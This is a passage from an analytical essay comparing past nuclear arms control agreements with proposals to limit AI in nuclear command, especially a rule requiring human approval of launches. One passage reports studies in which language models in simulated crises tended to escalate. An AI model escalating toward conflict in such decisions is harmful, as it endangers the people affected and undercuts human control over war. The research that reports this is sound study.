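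| INF Treaty, 1987 | Nuclear war in Europe at a few minutes' notice | Land-based missiles of intermediate range | Satellites and inspectors | 11 years | Until 2019 |
| Lima statement, 2024 | A machine ordering a launch | Who makes the launch decision | No agreed means | 2 years or about 40 | Two years so far |

The table leaves out the American disclosure of weapon locks in 1962, because it limited nothing and Moscow promised nothing in return.

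### Where each count starts

The starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The counts for the hotline and for long-range missiles begin with the first Soviet test of an intercontinental missile in 1957. The count for the test ban begins with the first nuclear explosion in 1945, but fallout from hydrogen bombs frightened the public, and counting from the 1954 Bikini test instead halves the lag to nine years. The count for the 1971 agreement begins in 1960, when the first American missile warning radar began operating in Greenland. The count for the ABM Treaty begins in 1961, when a Soviet interceptor destroyed a missile warhead in a test.

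The Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, the missile that led to the INF talks, in 1976. But both sides had owned missiles of similar range since the late 1950s, and counting from then would make the lag nearly 30 years. The lag for MIRVs is six years if it ends with the ceiling of 1974, or eleven if it ends with the unratified treaty of 1979. The ban on bombs in orbit has no lag only because nobody had put one there. Counting from the first satellite would give a lag of nine years.

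The lag before the Lima statement is the hardest to measure because it has several possible starting dates. Perimeter had automated part of a launch system some 40 years earlier, while the chatbots that brought AI to most politicians' attention were about two years old. Another possible starting date is when a military first uses machine learning in nuclear command, but outsiders don't know whether that has happened. The median of the eight older lags is 11 years, so diplomacy on AI can look either quick or very late by comparison, depending on the starting date chosen.

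### What separates success from failure

An agreement counts here as a success if it does its main job for at least ten years. The Lima statement is too recent to judge, and the 1971 agreement can't be judged because nobody knows how faithfully governments have reported warning faults under it. Of the other eight cases, seven succeeded and one, the attempt to ban MIRVs, failed.

Acting early helped keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and it might have stopped MIRVs, because a ban was easy to verify only until testing was finished. But the test ban, the limits on long-range missiles and the INF Treaty all worked despite coming more than ten years after the weapons first appeared. Prior crises explain even less about when agreements are reached. The hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year, but the ABM Treaty followed no comparable crisis, and the false alarm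 of November 1979 led only to a quarrel between Washington and Moscow.

Easy verification explains success somewhat better, since four of the seven successes were easy to check from the start. But the orbital ban lasted without it, and MIRV flight tests were as visible as anything in the table. Having sensors also does not settle how much checking is enough. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring can even make agreement harder. He imagines a deal in which the United States and China declare large AI training runs and report how they use their chips. Each side would worry about what the other's analysts could infer from those reports, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments, and so would disclose less. Opponents at home would point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access, which would revive the fear of spying. This adds a feedback loop to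 Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security.

The record better fits another pattern, in which the leading side accepted agreements that did not require it to give up an advantage it valued. The test ban left the United States free to test underground, where it was ahead. The missile freeze of 1972 left each side with the kind of weapon in which it led. A MIRV ban in 1970 would have ended the American lead, and the United States refused it. The INF Treaty fits the pattern less easily, because the Soviet Union had to destroy about twice as many missiles as the United States, but by then Gorbachev no longer thought they were worth having.

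Eight cases prove very little, even so. Take a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome and assign it to each case by tossing a coin. The chance that it separates the one failure from all seven successes is 2 in 256, or 1 in 128. A historian who tries 50 such features has about a one in three chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly:

1 − (127/128)^50 ≈ 32%

The cases are not independent either, since the same two governments negotiated nearly all of them and several came out of the same talks.

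Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues argue that this is because strict verification requires mutual trust when both sides feel very vulnerable. A database of treaties cannot test this explanation properly, because it omits the talks that failed. The paper also treats agreements without oversight as fragile, yet the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, which has almost no oversight, has outlived both the INF Treaty and New START.

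### What a precedent can teach

In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) writes that some scholars consider nuclear history an important aid to understanding competition over AI, while others consider it an irrelevant distraction from what is new about that competition. After reviewing 43 works, Hatz thinks much of this dispute overlooks how researchers use the nuclear record. Few want to copy a treaty. They borrow concepts such as deterrence and stability, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite bold past proposals to show that governments once took such ideas seriously.

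These uses don't require AI to resemble a bomb, and the differences can be instructive. An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground but a launch program does not, so one lesson of the test ban is that AI negotiators will need some other way to build confidence. Failed proposals can also offer lessons. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to one work in the review, Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Brezhnev had much the same objection to the American offer of a MIRV freeze in 1973.

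Hatz acknowledges that this kind of evidence is limited, because there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with a different treaty. The review also excludes works that argue for extending existing agreements to particular uses of AI, such as military decision support. The literature it describes is therefore mostly about governing AI as a whole, a far bigger task than governing its use in nuclear command.

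Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, drew three lessons from the nuclear record for military AI. Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions adopt those norms. Organised groups of experts can get arms control started. But many military uses of AI will remain vulnerable to "normal accidents", in which small faults in a complicated system combine in ways its designers did not foresee, so promises of "meaningful human control" will be largely inadequate.

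The lesson about experts has good support. Daley recounts how an international group of seismologists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the comprehensive test ban's monitoring system. The lesson about norms has weaker support, though the Trump administration repeated its predecessor's pledge on human control. The warning about accidents is the most troubling of the three for nuclear command. In June 1980 a bad chip and a test message combined in a way no engineer had foreseen and displayed a false attack. An officer who had seen only that screen would have been wrong about the attack despite being "in control".

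Scharre and Lamberth offer a more practical test. A limit has to be desirable, so states must want to restrain their rivals more than they want the weapon themselves. It also has to be feasible, which depends on whether the line is clear, whether states are able to comply, whether compliance can be checked, and how many states must join. The table gives rough judgements of three possible rules against these criteria.

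| Criterion | A person must approve every launch order | Limits on AI that assesses missile warnings | Limits on AI that finds submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of what states give up | Low, except to a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike | Moderate | High |
| Clarity of the line | High | Low, because the software is one part of a long chain | Low, because the same software tracks other vessels |
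| Ability to comply under pressure | High | Doubtful when minutes count | Doubtful in a war |
| Ability to check | Low | Low | Low |
| States that must join | Nine | Nine | More, because allies hunt submarines too |

Two of their findings favour a rule on launch orders. First, complicated limits have mostly failed in wartime but have worked in peacetime between two parties, and governments settle their command procedures in peacetime. Second, an agreement's legal status has little to do with its success, which is encouraging for an informal pledge like the one made in Lima. In their account, states usually keep to a limit because they fear the other side will respond in kind. That fear would do little to enforce a rule on launch orders, because a government that discovered its rival's automatic launch system would gain nothing by building one that might fire on a false alarm. The rule would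 have to depend on each government's wish to keep the launch decision for itself.

### The objections, and what is left of them

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls basing AI policy on the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed", chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre and Lamberth compare a rule of "no AI" to one of "no industrialisation" in the late nineteenth century. They add that states of that era managed to regulate particular industrial products, such as exploding bullets, without regulating chemistry.

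In *Dual Use Deception*, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how the difficulty of controlling such technologies depends on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian versions and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from the civilian economy, while a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The equipment that sends a nuclear launch order is much more like the silo because it has no civilian use, but warning software is more like the fermenter, since similar programs sort satellite images for farmers and insurers.

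Private ownership is another common objection. Fujimoto and Benz cite an argument by Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas companies lead in AI and may undervalue national interests. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, points out that the head of a company can release a powerful model to the public, which has no nuclear counterpart. This is a serious difficulty for rules on biological weapons or cyberattacks, but it matters much less for nuclear command systems, because no company can connect its model to a missile without a government's consent.

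Companies write and update much of the software that armed forces buy, so they will influence how warning tools behave. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe one attempt to involve them. In April 2026 more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, weapons laboratories and universities met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later issued seven principles, one of which is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay under meaningful human control. A second conference is due in April 2027. The model is the Pugwash meetings, where Soviet scientists learned about the locks on American nuclear weapons.

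Shaw and colleagues observe that AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes, not through objects that anyone can count or ban. Narrowing the rule to launch orders does not solve this problem, which is tolerable only because breaking the rule would bring little gain.

The rise of China as a third major nuclear power is mainly a problem for limits on numbers. Suppose that each of three states, with arsenals a, b and c, insists on having at least as many weapons as its two rivals combined. The first two demands are

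a ≥ b + c and b ≥ a + c

Adding them gives c ≤ 0, so the third state would have to disarm. No ceiling can satisfy all three. A rule about who approves a launch doesn't depend on the ratio between arsenals, and the United States and China would each gain from the other's compliance even if Russia stayed out.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, which is why states are spending so much on it. Nixon made the same argument about MIRVs, and it applies to software that finds submarines. It hardly applies to software that launches missiles without human approval, which adds little to a state's power and creates a new way to start a war by mistake. At the other extreme, Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, draws on the late 1950s and early 1960s to call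 for a détente built on AI arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union reached only narrow agreements in those years, and the arms race continued.

### How fast AI moves, and how fast diplomats do

AI is moving quickly. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a given sum buys may be doubling every 12 to 16 months. At that rate, it would increase by a factor of roughly 300 to 2,000 over 11 years, the median lag in the first table. He also puts investment in AI at up to $9 trillion over the next five years. The Arms Control Association cites a July 2026 warning from leading technologists that they "could be close to automating AI research", which would speed up AI development further.

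The experiments with language models in simulated crises also show how quickly AI is changing. Fujimoto and Benz report that in 2025, between Rivera's experiment and Payne's, another team tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove the tendency to escalate. Developers have already surpassed the models in all three studies. A treaty that named approved models would be out of date before most parliaments had voted on it.

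Diplomacy can also be quick once both sides want an agreement. Negotiators settled the text of the test ban in ten days and agreed on the hotline in about six months. The Outer Space Treaty took seven months from first drafts to signature, and the ABM Treaty took two and a half years from the opening of talks. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing needed about a week to announce their AI incident channel. Most of each lag passed before the governments wanted the same thing. That judgment is partly hindsight, because historians infer from the signature that they did, but it suggests that faster conferences would not have saved the MIRV ban.

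Negotiating without unwilling states also saves time. Wan and colleagues recommend the approach that produced the ban on cluster munitions, whose supporters agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The ban attracted 111 signatories, but not the United States, Russia or China. A treaty on nuclear command without those three countries would be quick to negotiate but nearly useless.

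### Why governments wait

The political scientist Justin Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow* that secrecy explains why states usually limit weapons they already have instead of weapons they can see coming. A government that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, and the rivals hide theirs. The leader therefore cannot tell how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is already emerging on both sides, and the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted leaders who suspect that their advantage will be brief.

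Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government gains one point for each year it leads, loses one point for each year after a rival catches up, and looks 20 years ahead. An immediate ban scores zero. If the government expects its lead to last 15 years, it expects waiting to score 15 − 5 = 10 points, so it refuses the ban. If the lead lasts only five years, waiting scores 5 − 15 = −10, which is worse than the ban.

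The United States led in MIRVs for about five years. Nixon's officials had foreseen the Soviet MIRVs and still preferred to have the lead while it lasted, so secrecy was not the main reason the United States refused a ban. Canfil's theory fits bombs in orbit better, since American officials suspected that an American programme would encourage a Soviet one.

Governments keep nearly everything about AI in nuclear command secret, so the theory predicts that they will delay limits on warning software and on software for finding submarines. Under the theory, they have less reason to delay limits on AI in launch decisions, where no government is known to be seeking a lead. Publishing design rules for warning and submarine-finding software might help a little by giving each side a better idea of how advanced the other is.

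### The pace of armed forces

Waiting may do less harm than it seems if armed forces absorb AI slowly, as Perry World House argues. They gain from a technology only after they have changed their training, doctrine and routines. Nuclear command adopts technology exceptionally slowly. Until 2019, the US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in a system that carries messages to its nuclear forces.

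Some recent evidence supports this. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continues on uses such as protecting nuclear communications from hackers. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) gives a more worrying account. It argues that integration is under way without the safeguards in place, and calls for every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways AI might make them fail.

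Both accounts can be true, since ordinary intelligence tools also inform nuclear decisions. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI for intelligence and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Wan and colleagues cite a press investigation that attributes a deadly strike on an Iranian school in February 2026 to old data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Whatever the cause, an intelligence service that relies on such tools every day will also rely on them when it reports on a rival's missiles. It may take months for AI to enter nuclear decisions this way.

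Nuclear commands adopt new technology slowly, which gives diplomats time, but diplomats have wasted such time before. More than five years passed between President Johnson's approval of the MIRV programme and the first deployment, and no limit was agreed. Nuclear commands are also slow to remove software once they have installed it, and Shaw and colleagues warn that the room for restraint narrows considerably once nuclear planners have adopted a capability. The claim that diplomacy must lag behind AI is therefore too strong for nuclear command, where the equipment changes slowly and a useful rule could be one sentence long. It is more persuasive for intelligence software, which changes quickly and which no government has offered to discuss.

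### Rules that age

How long an arms control agreement stays useful depends a good deal on how it defines the weapons it covers. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague banned projectiles that spread poison gas. The text did not mention canisters, which Germany used to release gas in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that early rules work better when they address a weapon's purpose than when they describe how it works. The ban on lasers intended to blind people is an example of a rule based on purpose.

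AI rules that refer to the technology are already becoming outdated. Some proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Daley regards such a threshold as a temporary measure, because better methods get more from the same chips and a model can gain abilities after training by spending longer on each problem. Export controls have a similar problem. An essay in Lawfare reports that new technologies appear too quickly for officials to keep the lists of controlled goods up to date.

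Some rules outlast the technology they were written for. Canfil, in *System Shocks*, finds that only some of the technologies that disrupt warfare also disrupt the law. The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971 refers to "unidentified objects", a term from the age of radar, but its threshold, a risk of nuclear war, still applies.

A rule that a person must approve every launch order would apply to any technology, whether a 1980s relay, a current language model or whatever replaces it. States would not have to agree on a definition of artificial intelligence to adopt it. Russia gave the lack of an agreed definition as a reason for opposing the UN resolution. The Arms Control Association also proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Engineers would have to revise the firebreaks as the software changed, but the human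 approval requirement they protect could stay the same.

Duties can also fail. Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were safe. Obeying usually meant surfacing, where the merchant ship could ram the submarine, shoot at it or radio for help. The rule was clear and concerned only what people did, but navies on both sides abandoned it in the Second World War because following it was too dangerous.

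A rule requiring human approval of a launch could likewise lose its effect if faster weapons or software left the president only a minute to decide, even though the government could still say it had kept the rule. Requiring a minimum time to read the evidence would help, and better software would not make that requirement obsolete, since people will not read much faster in 2040 than they do now. But a government that plans to fire before enemy warheads land can promise only as much time as the missiles' flight allows. The Arms Control Association therefore has a good case for also urging nuclear states to give up plans for prompt retaliation, since a president who can wait several hours has time to question the software.
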